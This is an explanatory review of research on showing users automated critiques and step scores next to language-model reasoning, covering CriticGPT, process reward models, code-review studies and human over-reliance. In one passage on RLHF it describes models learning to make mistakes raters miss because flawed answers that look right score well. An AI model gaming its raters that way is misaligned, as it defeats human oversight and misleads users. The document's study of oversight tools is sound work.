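# Showing users automated critiques and step checks alongside a language model's reasoning

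## Reasoning traces, checkers and reliance

Many language models now write intermediate text before they answer, in which they restate the question, try a calculation, find a problem and start again. Chat products often show users some of this text, either whole or as a short summary. A smaller group of interfaces also shows checks of the reasoning. Another model comments on it, or a program scores each line, looks up its factual claims or recomputes its sums. These checks are meant to help people catch mistakes they would otherwise miss. People might instead just trust the second system in place of the first, and only experiments can show which happens.

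The *reasoning trace* is whatever the user can see of the intermediate text a model writes on the way to its answer. The text on the screen can differ considerably from what the model wrote, so a user who reads a summary is judging only the summary. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) uses "trace" only for the model's own text and calls the form shown on the screen a "representation".

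A *step* is one unit of a trace that a reader or a program can judge separately. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, treat every sentence as a step, while *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses the smallest unit that the response exposes, such as a numbered line or a bullet point. When a step is a whole sentence, it can contain both a correct sum and a wrong assumption, and a single mark on it doesn't show the reader which one is wrong.

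### Reading a trace to find errors

Long reasoning traces are hard for users to check, even though the working is visible. People interviewed for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) found long traces overwhelming and had few ways to verify a step. Raters in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) rated the traces of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, as the least comprehensible and the most mentally demanding, although those traces were the most useful for training other models.

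A trace can also mislead readers about how the model got from one line to the next. Levy and colleagues deleted an early sentence from a trace, had the model regenerate a later sentence, and counted the deleted sentence as an influence if the new version differed in meaning. They then asked 80 paid participants, all with degrees, to pick which of four sentences had influenced a later one. The participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On the 25 questions where at least half of them chose the same sentence, that choice was right 40% of the time. The problems were grade-school arithmetic, so the low scores were not due to difficult subject matter.

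That result concerns what caused a sentence, but a reader looking for errors mostly cares whether the sentence is true. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls a trace valid when its reasoning is sound, regardless of how well it explains the model's behaviour. A wrong sum, for example, is an error regardless of how the model produced it. The experiment does undermine the habit of relying on intuition to trace a bad answer back to its source.

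In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) tested how reasoning traces affect people solving problems. The study was preregistered, with hypotheses and analysis fixed in advance. In it, 559 paid online participants answered ten logic questions in the style of the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, with help from a chat assistant. One group saw only the assistant's answer, another saw a summary of its reasoning and the answer, and a third saw the full trace first and had to press a button to reveal the answer. The researchers chose questions so that the assistant was right on five of the ten in every group, so a participant who always copied it would have scored 5.

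| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions answered correctly (of 10) | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Questions people thought they had right | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the assistant (1–5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

Full traces lowered scores and summaries left them unchanged, although the researchers had predicted that both would raise them. Both also raised trust. The people who did worst rated their own performance about as highly as everyone else did. In written comments, 35% of the full-trace group said they used the model as their main source of answers, and 21% said they worked out an answer first and then compared it with the model's.

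The drop under full traces comes from the weaker of the two comparisons, because the model changed along with the format. GPT-5, which served the other two groups, gives users only summaries of its reasoning, so the researchers switched to gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that shows its full reasoning. The writing style, the button and probably the kinds of mistake also changed. The comparison between summaries and answers alone is cleaner because both groups used the same model. In that comparison, summaries increased trust but did not improve performance.

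Nobody in the study worked without the assistant, and the published results do not separate the questions it got right from those it got wrong. A score of 5.46 looks like copying, but the data cannot show how much of the loss came from following wrong answers. The follow-up that Fernandes and colleagues propose would test checkers. It would compare questions that a calculator, a unit test or a search can settle in one click with questions that nothing can settle that way.

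The layout of a trace also affects how well people find errors in it. Lim and colleagues recruited 50 people through announcements in university classes and showed them short GPT-5 traces, some with a planted error, in six formats. With plain step-by-step reasoning, people located the planted error in 95.5% of cases and raised a false alarm on 7.7% of the correct traces. By a narrow margin, they preferred a format in which the model writes a plan and then carries it out, but with it they located 57.1% of the errors and raised false alarms on 19.2% of the correct traces. The sample is small and the traces averaged fewer than four steps, so the 95.5% is weak evidence of how well people would do on a trace that runs for pages.

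Some errors are also harder to see than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) took explanations of moral judgments about pictures and damaged each one by removing a needed premise (an omission), making two statements conflict (a contradiction), or adding a detail that was not in the picture or its caption (a hallucination). Each of 800 paid raters read one explanation and said whether it contained an error, without having to identify the faulty step. Raters flagged 69% of the contradictions and 66% of the hallucinations, but only 39% of the omissions. They also flagged 15.5% of the undamaged explanations, so even some of the 39% reflects a general tendency to suspect errors.

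Wording also affected the results. When explanations sounded confident ("definitely", "it is evident that"), 40.5% of raters reported an error, compared with 50.4% when explanations were hedged. Trust hardly changed. Raters who missed an error agreed with the model's judgment about as much as raters whose explanation had no error. Park and colleagues acknowledge a fair objection to the omission figure. People often leave obvious premises unsaid, so some raters may have noticed the gap and seen nothing wrong with it. Moral questions also lack the firm right answers that arithmetic has.

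### Kinds of checker

Arithmetic has its own omissions. Suppose that two items cost 150 and 90 euros, and that a 15% discount applies to the first item only. A model asked for the total writes this trace:

1. Together the items cost 150 + 90 = 240 euros.
2. With 15% off, the total is 240 × 0.85 = 204 euros.

The right answer is 217.50, because the first item comes down to 127.50 and the second still costs 90. Both lines read smoothly, and a reader who has forgotten the word "only" in the question will see nothing wrong with them.

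A *checker* is any automated system that judges another model's output. The invented examples below show what three kinds of checker might return.

| Checker | Step 1 | Step 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Critic | No comment | "The discount covers the first item only, but this line takes 15% off both." |
| Process reward model | 0.94 | 0.21 |
| Calculator | 150 + 90 = 240: correct | 240 × 0.85 = 204: correct |

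A *critic* is a language model that writes comments on problems in another model's output. A *process reward model* is a model trained to score each reasoning step, and people usually read the score as the chance that the reasoning is correct so far. An *external check* comes from something other than a language model's judgment, such as a calculator, running code or a logic solver.

A checker's *verdict*, its conclusion that something is right or wrong, is different from the evidence for it. The critic's comment includes evidence that the user can confirm by glancing back at the question. The score of 0.21 is only a verdict, so the user knows where to look but still has to check the step themselves. The score also needs careful interpretation. The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) distinguishes a step's coherence, whether the earlier steps supply what it needs, from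 its utility, whether it helps to reach the correct answer. Step 2 is coherent with step 1 but doesn't help to reach 217.50.

The calculator is right about everything it checks, but the user can still end up with the wrong price and two ticks beside it. *Measuring AI Reasoning* recommends explicit mechanical checks over judgments of plausibility wherever possible, and its examples include recomputing arithmetic and checking constraints. A constraint check would catch the discount error, but only if someone or something had first turned "the first item only" into a constraint. When the only check is recomputing the arithmetic, the advice is sound only for the arithmetic.

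Critics and scoring models can fail in ways a calculator does not. A *false flag* is a correct step or answer that the checker marks as wrong, and a *missed error* is a wrong one that it does not flag. If the critic in the example had objected to step 1, that would have been a false flag, since the two prices do add up to 240. *Precision* is the share of flags that mark real errors, and *recall* is the share of real errors the checker flags.

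Park and colleagues also tested six models that can read images on the damaged explanations. Like the raters, the models missed omissions more often than contradictions, finding 30% to 68% of the omissions and 70% to 94% of the contradictions. In a comparison of prompts, a generic question caught 31% of the omissions and a prompt that listed the types of error caught 79%, while both flagged 20% of the undamaged explanations. A prompt aimed specifically at omissions caught 90% but flagged half of the undamaged explanations.

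The effect on users depends on how common errors are. At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 traces had an omission, the most sensitive prompt would produce 90 correct flags and 450 false ones, a precision of about one in six. The prompt with the list would produce 79 correct flags and 180 false ones, or about three in ten. With either prompt, most of the flags a user sees would be false.

### Measuring reliance on a checker

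*Over-reliance* means following a system when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* means rejecting or ignoring it when it is right. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured both objectively, and they argue that neither trust ratings nor simple agreement can replace such measures. A person may agree with a system because it persuaded them or because they already thought the same. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes another common measure, the "switch fraction", which is how often people drop their first answer for the system's. It has a similar weakness because it counts switches to correct and wrong answers alike.

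The person's unaided answer matters for the same reason. One shopper might believe the total is 204, see the calculator's two ticks and keep that answer. Another might correctly work out 217.50, see the ticks and change to 204. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) sets out all eight combinations of right or wrong first answer, advice and final answer. The traditional definition counts both shoppers as over-reliant because both ended up with a wrong answer that the display seemed to support, while a stricter one counts only the second, who gave up a correct answer. Most of the experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review could make this distinction, since participants answered both before and after seeing the advice. Most also used novices, so they provide less evidence about experts.

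Studies also have to split results by whether the checker was right, because an average can hide how people respond to the checker. Suppose people judge 100 traces as right or wrong, with a checker whose verdict is correct on 80 of them. The figures below are invented.

| What the user does | Correct where the checker is right (80 traces) | Correct where the checker is wrong (20 traces) | Total |
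| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignores the checker | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| Copies the checker | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Uses the checker to find more errors | 66 | 14 | 80 |

The second and third users have the same total, ten points above the first, so a study that reported only totals would credit the checker with the same success in both cases. But the second user has stopped judging and copies every false flag and missed error, so their accuracy falls by exactly as much as the checker's does. The third user benefits on the traces where the checker is right, perhaps because its comment pointed to a line worth rereading, and can still overrule it elsewhere. The first user ignores the checker and so avoids its mistakes, but misjudges 24 traces for which the correct verdict was on the screen.

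Real groups mix copying and independent thinking. Some people copy on hard questions and think for themselves on easy ones, so a checker whose false flags fall mainly on hard questions will do more harm than its overall accuracy suggests.

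## Critic comments for people reviewing code

OpenAI researchers first built critics for paid raters, whose scores help train chat models. In this training, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, a model learns to write answers that raters score highly. If raters keep missing some kind of mistake, the model can learn to make it, because a wrong answer that looks right gets as high a score as a correct one. A critic could point out the mistake, but this only helps if checking a comment about a flaw is easier than finding the flaw, as it often is with a bug in a program.

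Two OpenAI studies, from 2022 and 2024, tested the idea with models that stronger ones have since replaced. In both, paid contractors looked for faults in whole answers, either summaries or short programs, and didn't see a reasoning trace. They could spend most of an hour on one program, which few ordinary users would do.

### Critiques of summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, gave contractors a passage, a question about one aspect of it, and a short summary that answered the question. In one example, the passage is a story about a quiet king who does all the work himself, with thanks to "Minecraft Steve" in the last line. The summary describes the setting as a medieval kingdom. A critique of the summary is that it should mention that the setting is a video game.

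The researchers trained the critic, a large language model, on critiques by contractors. It wrote eight critiques of each summary. The interface removed duplicates, sorted the rest by the model's estimate of how helpful each one was, and displayed that estimate beside the text. Contractors could click on a critique to copy it into their own list and then edit it. A comparison group wrote every critique from scratch. The researchers told both groups to list as many different flaws as they could and to read only as much of the passage as they needed.

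The critic had to produce critiques even for perfect summaries, where every comment shown would flag a problem that didn't exist.

Contractors who saw critiques listed about 50% more flaws. Most of the flaws they listed came from the critic, and they edited only 15% of the critiques they used. For summaries the model had written, the share with at least one listed flaw rose from 54% to 78%, and the average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. These figures don't show that the extra flaws were real, since people who see eight complaints will probably list some of them whether or not they are valid.

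The researchers had some contractors write misleading summaries, each with a serious flaw that was hard to spot. These writers later judged what other contractors had found in the summaries.

| Misleading summaries | Without critiques | With critiques |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planted flaw found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of critiques judged valid | 73% | 71% |

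People found more of the planted flaws, and their precision hardly changed. But because their lists of critiques were longer, the number of invalid critiques per summary also rose, from roughly 0.23 to 0.39 by the same figures. That may be worthwhile when the summary is known to contain a serious flaw. The validity check covered only these misleading summaries, so it doesn't measure how many false complaints contractors accepted about good ones.

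In an earlier trial, contractors found more flaws when they saw more critiques. They found 0.74 flaws per summary without help, 1.06 with four critiques and 1.31 with eight. They took about six minutes in all three conditions.

### Detecting a flaw and explaining it

Saunders and colleagues also trained the model to estimate the chance that a summary had a flaw, without identifying it. They could then compare the model's ability to detect flaws with its ability to explain them, using two methods of choosing between summaries that answer the same question. The first method picks the summary with the lower estimated chance of a flaw. In the second, the model writes a critique of each summary, and a person judges whether the critiques are valid and how serious they are. The method then picks the summary that fares better. If the first method picks better summaries, the model has some information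 about their quality that its critiques leave out.

The first method picked better summaries, and the gap did not shrink in larger models. Logic puzzles showed a similar gap, but six-digit addition and reading-comprehension questions showed the opposite result. The comparison slightly favours critiques because a person screens out the invalid ones, or, in the puzzles and addition, a program with the correct answers does.

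Someone using a critic may get no good comment on an answer that the same model would rate as probably flawed. This doesn't necessarily mean that the model can identify particular flaws but leaves them out. Saunders and colleagues point out that its estimate might reflect the writing style of a contractor whose summaries tend to be poor, which no reader would accept as a criticism.

Critics can also find bugs that a classifier misses. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained classifiers to tell whether someone had planted a bug in a program. On the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still found the bug about 54% of the time.

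### Training on planted bugs

CriticGPT, the critic that McAleese and colleagues built, is a model from the GPT-4 family. It reads a question and an answer containing code, then writes a list of comments, each attached to a passage it quotes from the answer.

In one example, ChatGPT had written a Python function that was supposed to open files only inside a folder called "/safedir". The function checks whether the file's path begins with "/safedir". CriticGPT's critique quotes that check and correctly points out that a path into a folder with a similar name, such as "/safedir2", would also pass. The critique also lists as problems that the function opens files only for reading and that it prints its error messages, and the researchers acknowledge that it overstates how serious these two points are. The reviewer has to work out which of the three comments describes a real security hole.

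Training a critic on human ratings brings back the original problem, because raters may be unable to check an obscure comment or notice what a critique has missed. To deal with this, the researchers had contractors add subtle bugs to ChatGPT's answers and then describe each bug as if they had caught it while reviewing someone else's code. One edit changed a function that should return several separate empty lists. After the edit, every entry referred to the same list, so changing one changed them all.

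To keep the bugs difficult, the researchers asked contractors to confirm that an existing critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. Each contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code, three written by models and one made from the contractor's own description of the bug. They rated each critique on a seven-point scale for whether it caught the planted bug, whether it missed any other severe problem, whether it contained a nitpick or an invented problem, and how good it was overall. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the overall rankings, and trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

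Raters agreed much more often on whether a critique had caught a specified bug than on whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. They could check the first judgment against the specified bug, but the others depended on their own understanding of the code.

CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught far more planted bugs than contractors did. On bugs that ChatGPT had produced by itself, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques in 63% of comparisons with human critiques and 63% of comparisons with ChatGPT's. OpenAI attributes the preference over ChatGPT partly to fewer nitpicks and invented problems. The human critiques were a modest standard, since McAleese and colleagues found that unaided contractors made fewer comments and sometimes didn't know the programming library in question. The researchers expect that some people could outperform the models.

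### Coverage against invented problems

Longer critiques are more likely to mention the real bug, but also more likely to include a nitpick or an invented bug. CriticGPT has a search procedure for adjusting this tradeoff without retraining the model.

The procedure begins by making the critic open a quotation from the answer, so that it has to comment on something. The critic continues from there in four different ways, and the reward model selects the best two. Each of those gets another forced quotation and four more continuations, and the cycle runs for four rounds in total. The first round yields four candidate critiques and the other three yield eight each, which makes 28. The winner is the critique with the highest value of

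score = r + λh

where r is the reward model's rating, h is the number of quoted passages, and λ is a bonus for each passage.

In an invented example, a critique with two comments has a rating of 2.0 and one with five comments has a rating of 1.4. With a bonus of 0.1 per comment, the short critique scores higher, at 2.2 to 1.9. If the bonus is 0.3, the long one scores higher, at 2.9 to 2.6. The researchers tried four settings, which produced between two and five comments on average, and used the one that averaged four for most of their results. Without the search, CriticGPT's comments were more precise but caught fewer problems.

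McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would help raters most. To find out, they would have had to collect a separate set of ratings and train a separate model for each setting, which was too expensive.

The best setting also depends on what the comments are for. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a later OpenAI code reviewer that deliberately gives up some recall for precision, because developers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. They want each comment to have a high expected value:

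p × (cost saved) − (cost of checking) − (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm)

Suppose that catching a bug saves an hour, checking a critic's comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes ten more. A comment is then worth showing only if it has more than about a 21% chance of being correct. The threshold would be much lower for a bug that could bring down a whole service.

The formula values each comment by itself and has no term for how developers treat code that receives no comments. Trębacz and colleagues warn separately that teams may start to treat a clean review as a guarantee. A tool that raises fewer false alarms could make that mistake more likely, since developers will have fewer reasons to doubt the tool.

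A better critic can reduce both missed problems and false alarms. GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could access the whole codebase and run code than when it saw only the changed lines.

### Reviewers working with the critic

In the human-machine experiment, contractors reviewed code with CriticGPT's comments already filled in. They could keep, edit or delete each comment, or add their own. They came from the pool that rates ChatGPT's answers, and they reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code and consult reference manuals, and the median critique took about fifty minutes. They often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often edited comments or added new ones. Contractors then rated the finished critiques without knowing who or what had written them, and they never rated their own.

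Teams of a contractor and CriticGPT wrote more comprehensive critiques than contractors working alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. The teams' critiques contained invented bugs and nitpicks less often than CriticGPT's, but more often than those of contractors working alone. Raters preferred the teams' critiques to those of contractors working alone in 60% of comparisons, about the same as the 63% for CriticGPT alone.

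Reviewers removed some of the critic's mistakes and let others through. They must have chosen what to delete with some skill, because deleting comments at random would have removed real bugs as well. At a given rate of spurious claims, reviewers working with the critic wrote more comprehensive critiques than the critic produced alone at any search setting. Their critiques contained invented problems more often than those of unaided reviewers, but part of that increase may reflect length, since raters marked whether a critique contained at least one invented problem, and a longer critique has more chances to include one.

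The paper reports how many comments reviewers kept and deleted, but not how many of the deleted comments were true or how many of the kept ones were invented.

Every program in the two main test sets contained a known bug, so the experiment couldn't measure how often a critic's false flags lead someone to reject a working program.

A smaller experiment by McAleese and colleagues did measure whether reviewers reached the right verdict. Contractors saw two solutions to a difficult competition problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed, along with a critique of each. They had twenty minutes to decide which solution was correct and could not run the code. The critiques did not significantly improve their accuracy. The critic was an early version without the search procedure, and the researchers suspect that it couldn't find the bugs itself. They had sampled many solutions to get pairs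 that people found hard to tell apart, but gave the critic only one attempt at each solution.

Saunders and colleagues met the same difficulty in 2022. Before they settled on counting flaws, they asked contractors to choose the better of two summaries, using the combined judgment of five unaided people as the standard. Critiques by other people improved accuracy, but the model's critiques improved it only slightly, and that gain could have been chance. In both studies, critics clearly helped people list flaws but did not clearly help them pick the better answer. For a user, deciding whether to accept an answer is more like picking the better answer than listing flaws.

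### Second looks at answers rated flawless

McAleese and colleagues also ran a CriticGPT model without the search on a large part of ChatGPT's training data. They used answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which were not about code. When the critic identified a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said the critic had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate exercise without critiques, a second rater gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of the answers that a first rater had called flawless.

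The two percentages describe different sets of answers, so they don't show that critiques made people four times as likely to notice serious problems. The 24% covers only answers in which the critic had already identified a problem, while the answers behind the 6% were selected without the critic. Suppose the critic flags 200 of 1,000 answers rated flawless, and contractors confirm a serious problem in 24% of those, or 48 answers. A second rater who read all 1,000 without help would reject 60 at the 6% rate. But if the critic flagged 500 answers, contractors would confirm problems in 120, twice as many as the second rater found. The paper doesn't report what share of answers the critic flagged, so either outcome is possible.

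Some of the confirmed problems may also not have been real, since there was no independent record of which answers had serious flaws. A contractor who accepted a convincing but mistaken critique would have added to the 24%. To measure the effect of the critique itself, the researchers could have taken the flagged answers and shown the critique to only half of the reviewers, chosen at random.

The 24% is more useful as a rough measure of the critic's precision. In about three in four of the cases the critic raised, all on answers that had already satisfied one rater, the reviewer did not report a serious problem. Some of the critic's complaints in those cases may have been fair but minor. A critic with this precision can still be valuable if it directs limited reviewing time to answers that are more likely to be bad.

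### Developers who start from an automated review

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) later tested the assumption that judging a critique is easier than writing one. People evaluated answers, critiques of those answers, and critiques of the critiques, written first by other people and then by a model. The paper reports support for its hypothesis that criticising a critique is easier than criticising the original answer. People may still accept a wrong critique even if they find it easy to judge.

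A critic's value to reviewers depends partly on whether it finds problems they miss. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared ChatGPT-4's suggestions with the comments human reviewers had left on 240 proposed code changes. ChatGPT suggested about 2.4 times as many improvements but found only 10% of the problems that people had raised. Because the two lists overlap so little, a developer who combined them would have more problems to consider than with either alone. However, the study analysed past reviews and did not test how developers behave when they can see an automated review.

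Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, did test that. They had 29 developers, all but one of them working professionals, review small Python and Java programs with planted problems such as duplicated code, misleading documentation and logic bugs. The developers did some reviews from scratch and started others from a review by GPT-4. For the rest, they started from a review that the researchers had written to list every planted problem and had presented as automatically generated.

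| | No automated review | GPT-4's review | Review listing every planted problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planted problems found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Problems reported per review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |

Developers who started from GPT-4's review reported more problems but found no more of the planted ones. On average, GPT-4's review already contained 42% of the planted problems. If developers had then searched as well as they did unaided, and if their oversights had been unrelated to GPT-4's, the combined reviews would have found about 71%. People and models probably miss some of the same bugs, so the expected figure would be lower. The developers' recorded comments also stayed close to the lines GPT-4 had pointed out, which suggests that they searched less. One bug GPT-4 missed made a number converter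 use base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal.

With 24 reviews in each condition, the study is too small to rule out a moderate benefit or harm. Developers kept 89% of the problems GPT-4 raised, but nobody separately checked which of those were real, so the study can't show how well developers recognised false flags. Two outside developers rated the problems' severity, giving an average of 1.6 out of 3 to the extra problems GPT-4 raised and 2.2 to the planted ones.

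Automated reviews saved no time, even when they listed every planted problem, because developers still had to read the comments and check them against the code. The automated reviews also did not make developers more confident in their own reviews.

Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the automated review only after developers have submitted their own comments. The review would then not influence where developers look first, and they could still check any problems it raised that they had missed. The researchers did not test this order.

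## Process reward model scores on reasoning steps

A process reward model scores every step in a trace, whereas a critic chooses what to comment on. Researchers developed these models as parts of larger systems, in which a program uses the scores to pick the best of many sampled solutions, decide which partial solution to extend, or reward a model during training. Most of these uses only require that better reasoning score higher than worse reasoning. A person reading a single trace wants to know whether a particular step is wrong, which is harder to tell from a score.

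### Training on human and automatic labels

In 2023, OpenAI researchers released PRM800K, a set of model-written solutions to maths problems with human judgments of the steps. A typical process reward model trained on such data is a language model with a small classifier attached. It takes the question and solution as input, and the classifier outputs a score q between 0 and 1 at the end of each step. Training reduces a penalty of −log q if the step is labelled "correct" and −log(1 − q) if it is labelled "wrong". A score of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.1 on a correct step and 2.3 on a wrong one.

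Human labels are expensive, so a later method called Math-Shepherd generates labels automatically. It cuts a solution off after a step, has a model finish it many times, and counts how often the result matches the known answer. In the earlier discount trace, step 1 adds the two prices and step 2 wrongly takes 15% off both. Suppose 20 of 32 continuations from step 1 reach the right answer, but only 3 of 32 from step 2 do, by going back and correcting the mistake.

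The simplest rule labels a step correct if at least one continuation succeeds, so step 2 would pass. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GenPRM*, found that many wrong steps pass under this rule. On hard problems, the rule can also reject a correct step, because every continuation after it may fail. Zhao, Liu and colleagues instead divided the success rate after a step by the rate before it and required a ratio of at least 0.8. Step 2 has a ratio of 0.15, so it fails. They also asked a language model to judge the steps and discarded every solution where the two sets of labels disagreed on any step, which removed about 51% of the candidates.

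Other methods need even less labelling. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, train only on whether the final answer is right, treating a solution as only as good as its worst step. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, don't use the correctness of the final answer either. They insert a plus sign after each step and a minus sign after a suspected first error, and measure how much probability an existing language model assigns to those signs. Their process reward model learns from these probabilities.

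### What a score can mean

Models trained in these different ways all score each step between 0 and 1, but the scores estimate different things. Suppose the discount question also asks for the change from 250 euros, and the trace continues with "3. The change is 250 − 204 = 46 euros." The scores below are invented.

| What the score estimates | Step 1 (total of 240) | Step 2 (204 after discount) | Step 3 (change of 46) |
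| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| This step follows from the lines before it | 0.94 | 0.21 | 0.97 |
| Everything so far is valid | 0.94 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| The solution will end with the right answer | 0.62 | 0.09 | 0.03 |

Step 1 contains no mistake, but it scores only 0.62 in the bottom row because adding the prices first makes it easy to discount both. A reader who took that score as a judgment of the step would look for an error that isn't there. In the top row, a reader might trust the 46 euros because the line scores 0.97.

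Jia and colleagues criticise scores based on continuations because such scores reflect how well the rest of the solution is likely to go, which makes the actual error hard to locate. Gadetsky and colleagues note that researchers use the name "process reward model" both for models that judge steps and for models that predict the outcome, so a reader can't tell from the name alone which kind of score is on the screen.

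### Steps after the first error

The subtraction in step 3 is correct but starts from a wrong total, so it isn't clear whether the step should count as right. Jia and colleagues call the correctness of such steps ill-defined because they inherit the earlier error. They instead label the partial solution from the beginning through each step. Once one partial solution contains an error, every longer one does too.

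According to Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, the annotators of PRM800K stopped at the first error and so avoided the question of how to label later steps. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) counts every step after the first error as wrong and acknowledges that this may not match how reasoning proceeds.

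The problem is worse in the long traces of reasoning models, which often correct earlier errors. Suppose the trace has a fourth step: "The discount was for the first item only, so the total is 217.50 and the change is 32.50." If every step after an error counts as wrong, this step does too, although it gives the right answer.

Gan and colleagues allow for recovery. Their model estimates two probabilities for each step. One is the chance that the step breaks reasoning that was sound, and the other is the chance that it repairs reasoning that wasn't. The chance that the reasoning is now sound is then

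new = old × (1 − break) + (1 − old) × repair

If the chance before step 4 is 0.20 and the break probability is 0.02, a repair probability of 0.90 raises the value to about 0.92, while a repair probability of zero leaves it at about 0.20. A display that colours steps by score could therefore show the corrected answer in green or red, depending on how the researchers defined the labels.

Scores can also recover when they shouldn't. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) plots the scores of several models along the same solutions and warns that one type, which learns mainly to rank steps against each other, may give high scores after a fatal error. Scores from the paper's proposed model drop at the first error and stay low, which is appropriate for a solution that never recovers but would hide a genuine correction.

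### Combining scores into one figure

Suppose a process reward model gives five steps the scores 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.60 and 0.92, and the interface can show only one score for the whole solution. The product is about 0.50 and the minimum is 0.60. If the scores estimate the chance of a right final answer, the best summary is the last score, 0.92, because it takes the whole solution into account.

Multiplying the step scores gives the chance that the whole trace is valid if each score is the chance that a step is valid *given that all the earlier steps are*. Scores that ignore the earlier steps would also work if errors were independent, but several steps often depend on the same reading of the question and fail together. If each score already means "everything so far is valid", multiplying counts an early doubt again at every later step. The product also doesn't account for later steps that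 correct earlier errors.

Under that second meaning, a score can't rise from 0.60 to 0.92 unless the last step repaired something, since adding a step can't make the earlier ones more valid. Gan and colleagues point out that ordinary process reward models can still produce such a rise because their training treats each stretch of reasoning separately and doesn't require the scores to be consistent.

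The minimum score shows which step to check first, but it ignores the length of the trace. Forty steps scored 0.98 have a minimum of 0.98 and a product of about 0.45. An interface that coloured each step by its score would make every step look likely to be correct, while one that displayed the product would suggest that the trace was more likely wrong than right. Small biases in the scores also matter at this length. Forty scores of 0.99 would give a product of about 0.67, and forty of 0.97 would give about 0.30, yet few readers could explain the difference between a step scored 0.97 and one scored 0.99.

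Gadetsky and colleagues use a formula that could make the display more informative. If r is each step's score, the chance that the first error is at a given step is 1 − r for that step multiplied by the scores of all earlier steps. In the five-step example, this gives a 50% chance of no error, a 36% chance that the first error is at step 4, and less than 5% for each of the other steps. A reader would know how likely an error is and where to start checking. In the forty-step example, the chance of an error is 55%, but the chance that the first error is at any given step is at most 2%, so the reader would still have to check every step. The formula makes the same assumptions as the product of the scores.

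Some models produce scores that can't be treated as probabilities. In *LSR-Ben*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five models whose scores didn't translate directly into right or wrong, so they used 40 labelled traces from every subject to find the best cutoff for each model. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) also tunes its cutoffs on part of the benchmark, and one of its methods judges a step by how much the score changes across it. A user has no labelled traces for tuning, and a score of 0.60 may be a pass from one model and a warning from another.

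For some training methods, only the order of the scores matters. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a correct step scores 0.85 and a subtly wrong alternative scores 0.80. These scores mostly work for a program choosing between the two steps. But a user typically sees only one of them, and a wrong step marked 0.80 looks fine.

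### False flags in long traces

A simpler display would drop the numbers and flag only the steps that fall below a cutoff. Suppose a 100-step trace has 2 wrong steps, and the checker catches 80% of wrong steps and flags 5% of correct ones. On average, it produces

- 2 × 0.80 = 1.6 true flags
- 98 × 0.05 = 4.9 false flags

Only about a quarter of the flags mark real errors, because correct steps outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1. The checker would have to flag no more than about 1.6% of correct steps for half its flags to mark real errors.

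The same checker would be much more precise on a short solution. In a ten-step trace with one wrong step, it would average 0.8 true flags and 0.45 false ones, a precision of 64%. On a 100-step trace with no wrong steps, it would raise about five false flags, and if these were independent, fewer than 1 in 100 such traces would have no flags. Users would soon learn that a flag somewhere in a long trace is very weak evidence of whether the answer is right.

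### Accuracy on ProcessBench

ProcessBench, the standard test for process reward models, contains solutions by various language models to maths problems from grade-school to olympiad level. Human experts marked the first wrong step in each solution or found that it had none. The model being tested has to identify that step or classify every step as correct.

The score combines two accuracies. One is the share of flawed solutions in which the checker names exactly the right step (a), and the other is the share of correct solutions that it clears (b). The overall score, called F1, is their harmonic mean:

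F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

A checker that locates 60% of the first errors and clears 90% of the correct solutions scores 72 on ProcessBench. One that never flags anything clears every correct solution but scores 0. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) explains that the measure balances sensitivity to errors against the tendency to flag correct reasoning. This F1 score combines those two rates, whereas F1 in most other fields combines precision and recall, so a score of 78 doesn't mean that 78% of flags mark real errors.

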